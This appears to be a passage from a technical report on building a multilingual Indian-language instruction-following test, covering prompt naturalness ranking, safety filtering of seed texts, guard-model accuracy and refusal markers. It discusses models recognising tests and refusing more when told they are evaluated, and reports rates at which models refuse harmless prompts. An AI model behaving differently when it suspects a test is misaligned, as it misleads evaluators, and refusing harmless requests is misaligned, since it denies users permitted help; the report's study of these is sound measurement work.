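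To check directly whether a model recognizes tests, a researcher could write two versions of a prompt with the same task and constraint, changing only a sentence of background so that one appears to come from a test and the other from a customer. If the pass rates differed over many prompts, the apparent setting would be the likely cause. Comparing a natural prompt with a stilted one wouldn't establish this, because the stilted one might just be harder to understand.

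### A procedure for blind ranking

Chalkidis's design can be adapted to prompts with constraints. The main change is that the real prompts must have constraints too, or raters will soon learn to pick the prompt without them.

1. **Collect real prompts.** WildIFEval can supply them in English. In a language with few public chat logs, ask native speakers for requests they have actually sent. Translating English ones would bring back the faults of translation. Keep these prompts separate from any examples given to the generator.
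2. **Make sets of three.** Combine one real prompt, one generated prompt and one from a crude template, matched as closely as possible by topic, task and type of constraint. The crude one is a control. If raters don't place it last more often than the others, they probably can't detect a subtler fault either.
3. **Hide the sources.** Shuffle the order within each set and use the same layout for every prompt. Leave spelling mistakes alone, since correcting them only in the real prompts would remove a genuine difference.
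4. **Choose raters who didn't build the test.** Use at least three native speakers who regularly use chatbots. Ask how likely it is that a real person would type each prompt, and allow ties. Remind them that professionals send formal requests, but don't give them the list of features that the generator was told to imitate.
5. **Ask what is wrong.** After each ranking, have the rater mark whether the lowest prompt has unnatural language, an implausible constraint or test-like wording. A rank alone doesn't tell the developer what to fix.
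6. **Repeat some sets without the constraints.** Give these to new raters. If the generated prompts do well without their constraints and badly with them, the request is fine and the constraint needs attention.
7. **Add model raters if useful.** Put each set in a new conversation, as Chalkidis did, so that a model can't learn the template from earlier sets. Report their rankings separately from those of the human raters.

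The results are easiest to interpret by comparing the real and generated prompts within each set. Suppose one rater puts the real prompt ahead in 50 of 120 sets, the generated one ahead in 30, and ties them in 40. If each tie counts as half a win, the generated prompts score (30 + 20) / 120, or about 42%, where 50% would mean no difference. Among the 80 sets without a tie, a split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 would occur by chance only about 3% of the time, so this rater can probably tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

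A score near 50% needs more caution. With one rater and no ties, the margin of error on 120 sets is about 9 points either way. If half the sets are ties, the margin on the remaining 60 is about 13 points. Each language and type of constraint needs enough sets to be scored separately, because a good average can hide a type that always sounds wrong. After rewriting the weak prompts, the developer should test again with new sets and, if possible, new raters, since the first group will have learned what to look for.

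## Keeping unsafe content out of generated prompts

A prompt can sound natural and match its checker but still repeat a stranger's home address or ask for propaganda. Such content doesn't help test whether a model can meet a required word count. IndicIFEval-Ground risks including it because many of its seed texts probably come from news sites, which cover riots, murders and court cases.

### Four ways in

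Unsafe content can come from the seed text, the keyword, the generator's additions, or a bad match between passage and task. The examples below are made up.

| Source | Example |
|---|---|
| Seed text | a crime report names a victim and her street, the task is a summary, and the prompt therefore includes the whole report |
| Keyword | several news stories quote the same slur, the ranking picks it as a keyword, and the prompt demands it four times |
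| Generator's additions | the generator wants an engaging setting and invents a bribe taken by a real official |
| Passage and task | a neutral report on a riot meets the task "speech", and the generator asks for a speech that stirs up one side |

Unsafe combinations of passage and task are the hardest to catch because each part is acceptable on its own. Choosing tasks at random can pair a report on a gang of car thieves with a request for "step-by-step instructions".

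### What it damages

Unsafe prompts can distort scores because a tested model may refuse them. A refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" fails a keyword-count constraint that the model could have met. Suppose a model gets the count right in 80% of its answers but refuses 5% of the prompts. Its score will be 0.95 × 0.80 = 76%, and a reader will attribute the missing four points to poor counting.

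The same refusal passes other constraints, such as avoiding the word "building" or being exactly one sentence long. Refusals therefore lower scores on required keywords and can raise scores on banned ones, which may add a little to the gap that Jayakumar and colleagues found between the two.

Unsafe prompts also affect the people who review them. *DELPHI* (Sun, Abzaliev and colleagues, 2023), a study of controversial questions, used GPT-3.5 to screen its sample for violence, self-harm and sexual content to protect its annotators. GPT-3.5 marked 11.4% of the questions as harmful. Annotators could also skip anything that made them uncomfortable. In IndicIFEval, a single reviewer per language reads about 400 to 500 grounded prompts, including any unpleasant ones.

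Finally, a published dataset is hard to withdraw. A private person's name in a local news story may be hard to find, but a prompt that includes the story puts the name in a file that researchers copy and developers may use for training.

### What each filter can catch

A developer can filter at six points. The earlier filters are useful even if a later one would catch the same passage, because they reduce the number of calls to the generator and the amount of text reviewers have to read.

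| Filter | What it examines | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus cleaning | whole websites and documents | calmly written reports of violence, private names |
| Classifier on the seed text | one passage | an unsuitable keyword or task |
| Instruction to the generator | passage, keyword and task together | anything the generator wrongly considers acceptable |
| Provider's blocking | the request to the generator and its output | anything the provider's rules allow |
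| Classifier on the finished prompt | the text that the tested model will receive | insults and allusions that only local people recognise |
| Human review | the prompt, with local knowledge | anything the reviewers aren't asked about |

#### Cleaning the corpus

The simplest cleaning method is a word list. For *Towards Leaving No Indic Language Behind*, annotators listed offensive words and phrases in 17 languages, and the team merged their list with a published one for 209 languages. Removing text that contained these words cut the corpus from 23.1 to 20.9 billion tokens, about 10%. The pipeline in *IndicLLMSuite*, which produced the seed texts for IndicIFEval-Ground, drops a document only if listed words make up a large share of it. This keeps a long article that quotes one insult, but leaves the insult in the corpus. Both methods miss incitement that contains no listed words.

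*Apertus* (2025), which describes an open multilingual model, instead uses trained classifiers to score documents for toxicity in nine languages, none of them Indian. The team removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language. Removing a fixed share is crude because the amount of toxic text varies between collections, so the rule removes harmless text from some and leaves toxic text in others.

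The Apertus team also used pattern matching to find email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers, and replaced each match with a marker. These patterns can't detect names or street addresses, the personal details a crime report is most likely to contain.

#### Checking the passage and the prompt

Most safety classifiers for language models, often called guard models, classify user requests or model replies, and a news passage is neither. Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba's Qwen team, includes "depictions of violence" in its violent category, so it might flag an ordinary report on a riot. A guard model that is given only the passage also can't take the task into account.

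The generator is the first to receive the passage, keyword and task together. Under the IndicIFEval template, it must write a safe instruction, or return a fixed sentence if the passage is unsafe or controversial. The template has no such option for an unsuitable task, so if one comes with a harmless passage, the generator has to find a safe version of the task on its own.

Running a guard model on the finished prompt, the kind of text it was built for, can catch these cases. If the guard model accepts the passage but flags the prompt, the cause is probably the task, the keyword or something the generator added.

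Human reviewers can recognise a local insult or a veiled reference to a massacre that a classifier misses, but only if someone asks them to check for such content. Jayakumar and colleagues asked their reviewers whether each prompt was meaningful, stated its constraint and needed an outside passage. None of these questions was about safety, so a clearly written request for an inflammatory speech would pass.

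### How a provider's block differs from a refusal

Companies that sell access to models often run their own filters on requests and responses. When this separate software blocks something, it usually returns a code with no text, unlike a refusal, which the model writes. Google's Gemini API, through which developers can use Gemini 2.5 Pro, returns roughly the following.

| Event | Text returned | Other information returned |
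|---|---|---|
| Filter rejects the request | none | a reason for the block, attached to the request |
| Filter stops the response | none, or only part | "SAFETY" or a similar code as the reason for stopping |
| Generator refuses | an apology or the fixed sentence | "STOP", the normal reason |
| Generator writes a prompt | the requested JSON | "STOP" |

The script should check both the text and the code, because it may record a block as a missing item or crash if it reads only the text, and it will accept a refusal as a finished prompt if it reads only the code. The developer should save both, along with the passage and the date, because a provider can change its filters without changing the model.

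A response can also be empty because the generator reached its length limit or because Google's software stopped it for repeating existing text too closely. Repetition is a particular risk for prompts that include a whole news passage. Jayakumar and colleagues don't report how many of their requests Google blocked or why.

Providers can also block prompts later, when a tested model is answering them. IFEval's public scoring code fails an empty response on every constraint. If a block leaves the response empty, the model therefore fails even a constraint that forbids certain keywords, which a written refusal can pass without doing the task either.

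### Unsafe and controversial are different

The IndicIFEval template treats "unsafe" and "controversial" passages the same way and defines neither word, though a passage can be one without being the other. A recipe for a poison is unsafe, but few people would dispute that. A report on a citizenship law may divide readers without endangering anyone.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines unsafe content as content that is harmful in most situations. It calls content controversial if its harmfulness depends on the context, or if developers of different applications would disagree about it. For instance, the developers of a children's app and of a writing tool for crime novelists might set different rules for a murder scene.

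The Qwen team had few human labels for this middle category, so they built it from disagreements between models.

1. They split the training data into two halves.
2. On each half, they trained strict and loose models by changing the mix of safe and unsafe examples.
3. They ran these models on the other half.
4. They labelled an item controversial if the strict and loose models disagreed.

In practice, then, "controversial" means close to the line between safe and unsafe. It doesn't mean that the public is divided.

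Sun and colleagues define controversy by how people react. They took questions from Quora and had up to five annotators rate each one on how likely it was to cause strong emotion among the general public and how likely people were to have opposing opinions about it. A controversial question needed an average of at least 4.0 on both ratings.

| Question | Strong emotion | Opposing opinions | Controversial |
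|---|---|---|---|
| "Does God exist?" | yes | yes | yes |
| "Is it ever okay to harm someone for no reason?" | yes | no | no |
| "What breed of dogs are most cheerful?" | no | yes | no |
| "Is the Earth flat?" | no | no | no |

Sun and colleagues treat harm as a separate matter, so a question can be harmful, controversial, both or neither.

The two definitions probably classify the Assamese prompt about a hunger strike against the citizenship act differently. In Assam, the prompt is likely to meet both of Sun and colleagues' conditions. But Qwen3Guard's category for politically sensitive topics covers only deliberately creating or spreading false information, and the prompt just asks for a short report. Filtering out political disputes with Qwen3Guard's middle label may therefore leave most of them in.

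#### People and models disagree about controversy

Of the 29,201 questions that Sun and colleagues sent to annotators, only 2,281 (7.8%) qualified as controversial. The annotators often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was about 0.35 for both ratings.

GPT-3.5 rated far more questions as controversial than the annotators did. It had earlier rated every question from 1 to 5, and Sun and colleagues deliberately chose mostly questions with high ratings. In the final sample, GPT-3.5 had rated 24,429 questions 4 or 5. Even if these included all 2,281 controversial questions, the annotators confirmed only about 9% of them. The threshold of 4.0 on both ratings was high, and GPT-3.5 is an old model, but the gap suggests that a generator's instructions should define "controversial".

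The definition also depends on which public is meant. Sun and colleagues chose native English speakers who had long lived in Western Europe and asked them about opinion in the "Western world". These annotators couldn't be expected to know which land dispute or film divides people in Kerala.

It is better to remove unsafe prompts but keep controversial ones, mark them, and report scores with and without them. Removing every controversial passage would avoid some refusals, but it would also remove much of the material about public life that makes prompts specific to a place. The losses would differ between languages, depending on what was in the news when the text was collected.

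### How accurate guard models are across languages

Papers on guard models usually report an F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision, P, is the share of flagged items that are unsafe, and recall, R, is the share of unsafe items that the model flags. The score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

often multiplied by 100. A guard model that flags everything has perfect recall but poor precision when most items are safe.

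#### The middle label can move the score by 40 points

To compare Qwen3Guard with models that have only two labels, researchers must count "controversial" as either unsafe or safe. The table shows F1 scores for the largest Qwen3Guard model, which has 8 billion parameters. The last row comes from *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a paper on a competing guard model.

| Test | Controversial counts as unsafe | Controversial counts as safe |
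|---|---|---|
| RTP-LX prompts, English | 92.1 | 74.8 |
| RTP-LX prompts, average of 30 languages outside the main ten | 83.9 | 43.9 |
| ToxicChat prompts, English | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| Multilingual test in *YuFeng-XGuard*, languages outside the main ten | 79.5 | 86.7 |

The stricter rule is far better on RTP-LX, a test of toxic language, and worse on the other two tests. The tests have different thresholds for what counts as unsafe, so the better rule for a new set of prompts depends on the threshold its developer wants. A few hundred passages labelled by native speakers would be a better guide than any published average.

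Few of Qwen3Guard's training examples were in Indian languages. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* lists 13 main languages, none of them Indian, and all other languages together made up 5.6% of the examples.

#### Results for Indian languages

In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model on ten Indian languages and English, and also tested it on six languages that weren't in its training data. The table shows F1 scores for user prompts in five of the languages that IndicIFEval covers. The culture-specific prompts are about topics such as religion and caste.

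| Language | In the training data | All prompts | Culture-specific prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | yes | 88.7 | 84.9 |
| Tamil | yes | 87.2 | 84.4 |
| Nepali | no | 83.9 | 81.6 |
| Assamese | no | 82.9 | 80.1 |
| Sanskrit | no | 79.1 | 77.9 |

The model did worst on culture-specific prompts in languages it hadn't been trained on, which is where seed texts from Indian news are most likely to cause problems. The study covers all of IndicIFEval's 14 languages except Odia.

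These scores may not carry over to real Indian text. Bramhecha and colleagues used Google Translate to produce their data from English and, for the culture-specific part, from Hindi. Translated prompts may lack the slang and allusions that a native writer would use.

They also report that the model never rejected a safe prompt in XSTest, a set of 450 English prompts that checks for exaggerated caution. That result is unreliable because the reported accuracies, 58.67% overall and 58.57% on unsafe prompts, are consistent only if they counted just one of the 450 prompts as safe. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, so something probably went wrong with the labels.

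*Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) reports a smaller comparison with human judgment. Annotators judged models' responses to 50 harmful prompts per language, and Qwen's guard model matched their judgments 100% of the time in Korean, 86% in both Bengali and Telugu, and 70% in Swahili. With 50 prompts, the margin of error around 86% is about 10 points either way. The annotators read Korean translations, so they could have missed something in the Bengali or Telugu originals.

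A different script may cause further errors. *BanglaShield* (2026) provides a way to measure this, with 10,245 prompts that each appear in Bangla script, in Latin letters and in a mixture of Bangla with another language. IndicIFEval's published examples use native scripts, but seed texts from social media might not.

#### False alarms

Two guard models can have almost the same F1 score but differ widely in how much harmless text they flag. *Exstill* (2026) compares several on 21 public tests in six languages, none of them Indian. Its own 4-billion-parameter guard model came within about one point of Qwen3Guard's 4B version on F1 but flagged only 9.8% of harmless items, less than half of Qwen3Guard's rate. The model's developers ran this comparison, so an independent test might show a smaller advantage.

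False alarms matter most when unsafe passages are rare. Suppose a language has 400 seed passages and 8 are unsafe. A guard model that catches 7 of them and flags 20% of the rest will flag 85 passages, 78 of them harmless. If there are plenty of spare passages, the developer can discard all 85, although this will remove harmless reports on crime and politics more often than recipes. If spare passages are scarce, a person should check the flagged ones. The false alarm rate may be lower on ordinary news than on safety tests, which often include harmless items that look dangerous.

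### How often models refuse harmless requests

Models may refuse some prompts even in a perfectly filtered set. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, gave ten models the same 500 prompts in each of 12 Indian and South Asian languages. The set includes 125 harmless prompts, such as a question about the capital of Kerala. Models refused between 4% and 9% of these overall, but the rates in the worst cases were far higher.

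| Model | Language | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Punjabi | 61.6% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | Hindi | 33.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Odia | 24.0% |
| Llama 4 | Telugu | 23.2% |

Grok-3 and GPT-4o Mini refused least often. GPT-4o labelled the responses, and its instructions classed an "appropriate refusal" as a safe response but also had a separate label for refusals, so some refusals may have been labelled safe and left out of these figures.

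Across the whole set, all 12 translations of a prompt got the same label from a given model only 12.8% of the time. Full agreement can be this rare even when most translations get the same label. If each translation independently had an 84% chance of getting the usual label, all 12 would get it about 12% of the time. The variation is still large enough to matter when a test compares languages, because a model might refuse a prompt in Odia and answer the same one in Hindi.

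*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters on 200 harmless prompts in each of five Indian languages and English. The models refused 6.9% of the Indian-language prompts, and 11.3% when a note before the prompt announced a formal safety evaluation. In English, the note raised the refusal rate by only 1.1 percentage points. The IndicIFEval template's ban on words such as "test" and "evaluation" may therefore prevent a few refusals, although a stray "evaluation" in a prompt is a much weaker signal than the note.

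Garg and colleagues counted any unhelpful response as a refusal, so some of the 6.9% may reflect weak language skills rather than caution. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports a similar average refusal rate of 9.8% for harmless prompts in languages with little training data.

Newer commercial models refuse much less often, at least on medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) has 400 open-ended medical questions in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of them, or about 16 of 3,600, and 14 of those were in Swahili and Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused about two questions and Gemini 3 Flash none. The study counted only explicit refusals with no useful information, a narrower definition than Garg and colleagues used.

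None of these studies measures how often models refuse a neutral writing task about a political dispute, such as the report on the hunger strike. The medical results suggest that refusals will hardly affect the scores of the strongest commercial models. Refusals could have a larger effect on the scores of the small open models that make up much of IndicIFEval's comparison.

A developer can measure this directly by labelling refusals before running the checkers. Qwen3Guard can label them, and its 4B version reached an F1 score of 94.6 for detecting refusals on XSTest, which is in English. For other languages, native speakers need to check the labels. When Garg and colleagues had native speakers review a different model's labels, Cohen's kappa was between 0.85 and 0.91 in four Indian languages but only 0.56 in Telugu, where four prompts caused most of the disagreements.

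## Refusal markers for controversial seed texts

A refusal marker is a fixed string that the generator must return instead of a prompt when it judges a seed text unsuitable. Jayakumar and colleagues use the same marker in all four templates for IndicIFEval-Ground. The last line of each template requires the generated prompt to be safe, and requires the generator to return only "This context contains controversial themes" if the passage itself is "unsafe or controversial".

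The two halves can conflict. A report on a murder trial could lead to a safe prompt, such as a request for a notice about road closures around the courthouse. The first half allows that prompt, but the second half rules it out if the generator classifies the report as unsafe.

### What the marker makes easier

The generator already has to process the passage, so the check adds one line to the instructions and no extra model call. With 400 passages in each of 14 languages, a separate call for each passage would add 5,600 requests. That is manageable for a single test, but avoiding separate calls saves more for someone who generates hundreds of thousands of prompts.

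A script can easily find and remove the string, because no real request would consist of that sentence alone. It can also count the removals, as long as the developer saves the raw outputs.

The marker also lets the generator decline to write a prompt when the seed text is unsuitable. A generator that must always return a prompt might repeat the harmful content, write something unrelated to the passage, or refuse in its own words. A detection script written for English would easily miss a refusal in Odia or Sanskrit.

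### Problems with the wording

The template doesn't define "controversial", so the generator may sometimes take it to mean close to the safety line and sometimes likely to divide the public. The GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, reported an older example of similar inconsistency in *Experiments In Meme Tracking*. It asked ChatGPT four times whether the same article on Saudi dress rules was biased. ChatGPT found no clear bias twice, listed several possible biases once, and once gave an answer in between. Newer models may be more consistent, but a vague question can still produce different answers.

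The single string also doesn't record whether the generator rejected a passage as unsafe or only as controversial. If the developer later decides to keep passages about political disputes, somebody has to reread every rejected passage to find them.

A refusal marker written as a plain sentence also conflicts with the template's output rule, which allows only JSON with the fields "instruction" and "constraint". The generator can combine the two rules by putting the marker in the instruction field and copying the constraint into the other. A script that checks only the format would accept this as a normal item, and the tested model would receive "This context contains controversial themes" as its entire prompt. Almost any reply would satisfy a constraint that bans a keyword but fail one that requires a keyword four times. Some providers offer a setting that forces a model to return JSON, which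 would prevent the generator from returning the plain sentence alone.

A search that requires the whole output to match the marker exactly would also miss small changes to the marker. The generator may translate it into Assamese, because the rest of the prompt must be in the target language, or paraphrase it as "The passage deals with a sensitive dispute". It may also add a full stop, keep the quotation marks from the template, or wrap the sentence in the code formatting that the template uses for its JSON example.

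### Sorting the generator's outputs

A script should first set aside any request that the provider blocked. Harmless material can trigger a block. *An LLM's Apology* (2025), a test of how well models write excuses for cancelling plans, lost four items to blocks when its developers ran it on OpenAI's o1-mini. The filter flagged one of them, about tidying a bedroom, as sexual content.

The script can then sort the remaining outputs into four categories:

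```
function sort_output(text, sent_constraint, markers):
    body = remove_code_formatting(text)

    if clean(body) is in markers:
        return "marker"

    if body is JSON with text in "instruction" and "constraint":
        if clean(instruction) is in markers:
            return "marker"
        if starts_like_a_refusal(instruction):
            return "other refusal"
        if clean(constraint) equals clean(sent_constraint):
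            return "valid item"
        return "malformed"

    if starts_like_a_refusal(body):
        return "other refusal"
    return "malformed"
```

Here "clean" standardises the characters, lowercases the text, and removes outer spaces, quotation marks and final punctuation. The list of markers contains the English sentence and a native speaker's translation. The table shows how the script would sort some invented outputs.

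| Output | Category |
|---|---|
| JSON with a request for a ferry notice and the right constraint | valid item |
| the marker in quotation marks, with a full stop | marker |
| JSON with the marker in the instruction field | marker |
| "I'm sorry, but I can't write about this passage." | other refusal |
| "The passage deals with a sensitive dispute." | malformed |
| JSON with the keyword count changed from 3 to 2 | malformed |

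The script compares the marker with the whole output or the whole field. If it searched for the phrase "contains controversial themes" anywhere in the text, it would delete a legitimate request to review a film that contains controversial themes.

A paraphrased refusal marker ends up among the malformed outputs, so a person should read those outputs before discarding them. A "valid" output has the right form, but its prompt could still be unsafe or state the constraint wrongly.

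It makes sense to retry when the output is malformed, but not when the generator returns a refusal marker. Suppose the generator returns the marker for a certain passage 70% of the time. A single attempt produces a prompt 30% of the time, but a script that makes up to four attempts gets one about 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), so the retries undo most of the filtering.

### Two contested passages that produced prompts

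Jayakumar and colleagues don't report how often the generator returned the marker, either in the paper or in the pipeline description on the front page of their repository. The number of prompts that reached the reviewers ranged from 392 in Kannada to 527 in Hindi. The paper gives only a rough range for the number of passages, so readers can't use these counts to work out how many the marker removed.

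A screenshot of the review sheet shows that the generator wrote prompts from some controversial seed texts. It includes the two Assamese prompts about citizenship, one of which is on the hunger strike against the Citizenship (Amendment) Act. India's parliament passed the act in 2019. It eased citizenship for non-Muslim migrants from three neighbouring countries and set off large protests in Assam, where citizenship is one of the most clearly controversial topics in recent politics. The screenshot doesn't show whether the reviewer later accepted the two prompts.

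The generator may not have classified the passages as controversial, or it may have treated a request for a short report as harmless and ignored the second half of the line. Read literally, the template required the marker. But both prompts are for ordinary news writing, so whether they count as errors depends on what "controversial" was supposed to mean.

The hunger-strike prompt is also more specific than the other prompt. It names both the act and the student organisation behind the protest, while the other mentions only "a special bill", without enough detail for the tested model to identify it. The passage may have been vague, or the safety line may have led the generator to leave out the name, which would have made the prompt less clear without removing the topic.

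### Auditing a marker

Measuring how well a marker works requires native speakers to label the seed texts without knowing which ones the generator rejected. In a hypothetical example, a developer sends 400 seed texts to the generator, which returns the marker for 30 and writes prompts for the other 370.

| Native speakers' label | Generator returned the marker | Generator wrote a prompt | Total |
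|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Controversial but safe | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| Neither | 6 | 354 | 360 |
| Total | 30 | 370 | 400 |

The template treats unsafe and controversial passages alike, so the generator should have rejected 40. It rejected 24 of them, plus 6 that it should have used:

precision = 24 / 30 = 80%

recall = 24 / 40 = 60%.

Accuracy is a poor measure when most passages are harmless. The generator correctly returned or omitted the marker for 378 of the 400 passages, an accuracy of 94.5%, but a generator that never returned the marker would reach 90%.

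If the developer instead wants to remove only unsafe passages, the same outputs give different scores. Recall rises to 8 / 10, or 80%, but precision falls to 8 / 30, or 27%. A marker with two versions, one for unsafe passages and one for controversial ones, would let the developer restore most of the 16 controversial passages without rereading all 30.

#### Estimating misses from a sample

Reviewers can read all 30 rejected passages in an hour or so, which is enough to calculate precision. Finding the 16 misses is harder because they are scattered among 370 passages that produced prompts. The developer can have reviewers label a random sample of those and scale up the result:

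estimated misses = 370 × (misses in the sample / size of the sample).

The table shows the results that typical samples would give. The ranges are 95% Wilson intervals, which are standard for small proportions, adjusted for sampling from only 370 passages. For simplicity, they treat the 24 correct rejections as known.

| Passages sampled | Misses found | Estimated total misses | Plausible range | Plausible recall |
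|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 15 | 4 to 46 | 34% to 84% |
| 100 | 4 | 15 | 7 to 32 | 43% to 78% |
| 200 | 9 | 17 | 11 to 25 | 49% to 69% |
| 370 | 16 | 16 | exact | 60% |

A sample of 50 is hardly enough to distinguish a good marker from a bad one. It has a 9% chance of containing none of the 16 misses, which could lead the developer to conclude that the marker catches everything. A sample of 200 gives a usable estimate, but labeling all 370 may be simpler.

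A guard model can reduce the number of passages reviewers need to read. Suppose it flags 60 of the 370 passages. Reviewers read all 60 and find 12 misses, then read a random 62 of the other 310 and find one. Each passage in the random sample represents five of the 310, so reviewers estimate 12 + 5 = 17 misses after reading 122 passages. The estimate depends heavily on the one miss in the random sample, so the developer should report a range with it.

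The native speakers' labels are uncertain too. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) had two people decide whether to remove each of 500 English sentences from a training corpus. The two agreed 85% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.46, because two people who keep most sentences will often agree by chance. An audit should therefore have at least two people label each passage and report how often they disagree.

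Stranisci and colleagues also asked what harm could come from keeping each sentence and from removing it. Asking about removal would be useful in an audit of seed texts, because a reviewer asked only about danger has no reason to mention what the test would lose.

### How removals change the topics

A filter can change what a collection is about even when each removal seems reasonable. The best evidence comes from filtered training corpora. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a large collection of English web pages. Its developers had dropped every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words, originally made to keep them out of a search engine's suggestions.

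Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the dropped pages into groups by topic. Groups with largely sexual content made up only 31% of the pages, and others covered science, medicine, law or politics. The filter also removed 42% of the pages that a language model classed as African American English and 32% of those it classed as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English. The classifier learned these varieties from tweets and probably misclassified many web pages, but the gap is very large.

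Filters differ in what they remove. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested seven on samples of web text. A list of sexual words cut mentions of Western women by 4.2% and of Western men by 2.3%, while a filter that kept pages resembling well-regarded web text cut mentions of Western women by 33.1% and of Western men by 44.6%. Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones often describe their filters vaguely or not at all. The missing marker count for IndicIFEval fits that pattern.

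Trained classifiers also have this problem. In the 2026 audit, the annotators would have kept 91.3% of the sentences that guard models had flagged. That figure doesn't apply to web text in general, because Stranisci and colleagues chose many of the sentences because the filters and guard models disagreed on them. They also found that three guard models flagged sentences mentioning transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as those mentioning cisgender people.

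#### Uneven losses between languages

The seed texts for IndicIFEval-Ground come from different mixtures of sources depending on the language. In the verified part of the corpus, *IndicLLMSuite* lists 2,540 million tokens from websites and 79 million from PDFs for Malayalam, compared with 54 million from websites and 1,275 million from PDFs for Sanskrit. The PDFs include old books and school textbooks, but also parliamentary debates and radio news. A rule against controversial passages would probably remove more from a language whose text comes mainly from current news sites.

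The generator may also apply the rule differently in each language. The GDELT Project reports that commercial models blocked large parts of some countries' public debates while letting others through. Its tests were informal and used older models, so they are a reason to check for differences between languages but don't show how large those differences are.

Uneven filtering sometimes affects English more than smaller languages. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a filter that removes training examples likely to make a model less safe. On a set of real chatbot conversations, it removed English examples 1.46 times as often as those in other languages. Removing a fixed share from each language, as *Apertus* did, makes the removal rates equal, but the removed text could still be mostly about politics in one language and mostly about crime in another.

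This could affect scores. Suppose two languages each have 400 seed texts, 100 of them about politics. The generator rejects 10 of the political texts in the first language and 60 in the second, and accepts all the other texts.

| | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Political passages left | 90 of 390 | 40 of 340 |
| Political share | 23.1% | 11.8% |
| Score of a model that passes 60% of political prompts and 80% of others | 75.4% | 77.6% |

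The model is equally good in both languages but scores about two points higher in the second. Jayakumar and colleagues already advise against comparing languages on this half of the test because the prompts differ. Uneven removal would add a difference that isn't visible in the finished prompts.

The simplest protection is to keep a record of what the generator rejected. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) describes a similar practice for a small Hindi language model, whose developers moved 498,892 documents with high toxicity scores into a separate subset instead of deleting them. These made up 0.6% of the documents but 1.7% of the tokens, so the filter had removed unusually long documents. This would have been hard to discover if the developers had deleted them.

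A test developer could publish the identifiers and broad topics of rejected passages without reprinting the text. With both published, a short script could count refusal markers by topic and language. The IndicIFEval prompts already have keys that contain the language, the keyword, the count and what appears to be a document identifier. Counts for single keywords would be too small to mean much.

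### Other ways to reject a passage

#### A status field with a reason code

The generator could return JSON every time and record its decision in a separate field. A rejection might look like this:

```
{
  "status": "rejected",
  "reason": "private_person",
  "contested": false,
  "instruction": null,
  "constraint": "ferry should appear 3 time(s)."
}
```

This removes the conflict with the JSON rule. The codes stay in English whatever the language of the prompt, so the script doesn't need a list of translated markers. The script can also reject contradictory combinations, such as a status of "rejected" with a finished prompt in the instruction field.

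The "reason" field needs a short list of defined codes, such as graphic violence, a private person's details, dangerous instructions and incitement. Another code could cover harmless passages that don't suit their task. A separate "contested" field marks political disputes. For the hunger-strike prompt, the generator could set the status to "accepted" and "contested" to true.

The fields should come in this order because a model writes its output from beginning to end. If the status came last, the generator would write the prompt before recording a decision about it.

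Better formatting doesn't improve the generator's judgment. The generator may still miss the same passages or choose the wrong code, and a list of possible dangers might make it reject more passages. An audit therefore has to check the codes too. Thirty rejections spread across five codes would give about six cases per code, which is enough to spot an obvious misunderstanding but too few to estimate an error rate.

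#### A separate classification call

A second model can classify each passage before the generator receives it. This classifier doesn't also have to write an engaging prompt, and the developer can test or replace it without changing the generator's template.

The choice of classifier matters. Stranisci and colleagues ran three guard models on 257,210 sentences that had passed four simpler filters, and compared the most common reasons for an unsafe verdict.

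| Guard model | Most common reasons, as a share of its unsafe verdicts |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard | intellectual property 34.7%, privacy 33.9% |
| MD-Judge | representation and toxicity 75.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | non-violent illegal acts 24.0%, politically sensitive topics 22.8% |

A developer who used Llama Guard would therefore lose a different set of passages from one who used Qwen3Guard. The Qwen3Guard result also suggests that a category's written definition may not predict what the model flags. Its politically sensitive category officially covers only false information, yet it accounted for more than a fifth of the model's unsafe verdicts here, counting "controversial" as unsafe. Some of those sentences may have contained false claims, but a developer who wants to keep political news should read a sample of what the model flags.

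#### Searching for "sorry"

Older pipelines had no agreed marker and looked for signs of refusal in ordinary text. *WizardLM* (2023) describes a model trained on instructions that ChatGPT had rewritten, often to make them harder. After each rewrite, ChatGPT answered the new instruction. If the answer contained "sorry" and had fewer than 80 words, the pipeline treated the rewrite as a failure and put the original instruction back in the pool to try again in the next round.

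*WizardLM*'s rule checks the answer to a finished instruction, whereas the IndicIFEval marker replaces an instruction that the generator declines to write. *WizardLM* also took a short apology as a sign that the instruction was too difficult, although a model may apologise because the request is unsafe.

The length limit protects long answers that happen to include an apology, but not short ones. If the instruction is to write a two-line email apologising for a late delivery, a perfect answer would probably contain "sorry" and fail the check. The rule also misses "I can't help with that" and every refusal in another language. These errors would matter for IndicIFEval-Ground, where email is one of the sixteen tasks and the prompts are in 14 languages.

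Developers still use phrase lists. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) reports a filter that removed questions when models' answers contained phrases such as "as an AI", "I don't have" and "I'm not human". It kept 11,515 of 15,000 questions, or 76.8%. The removed questions were typically about personal experiences, emotions or physical sensations, so the filter also changed the mix of topics. "I don't have" is also common in ordinary writing, as in a story whose narrator says "I don't have much time".

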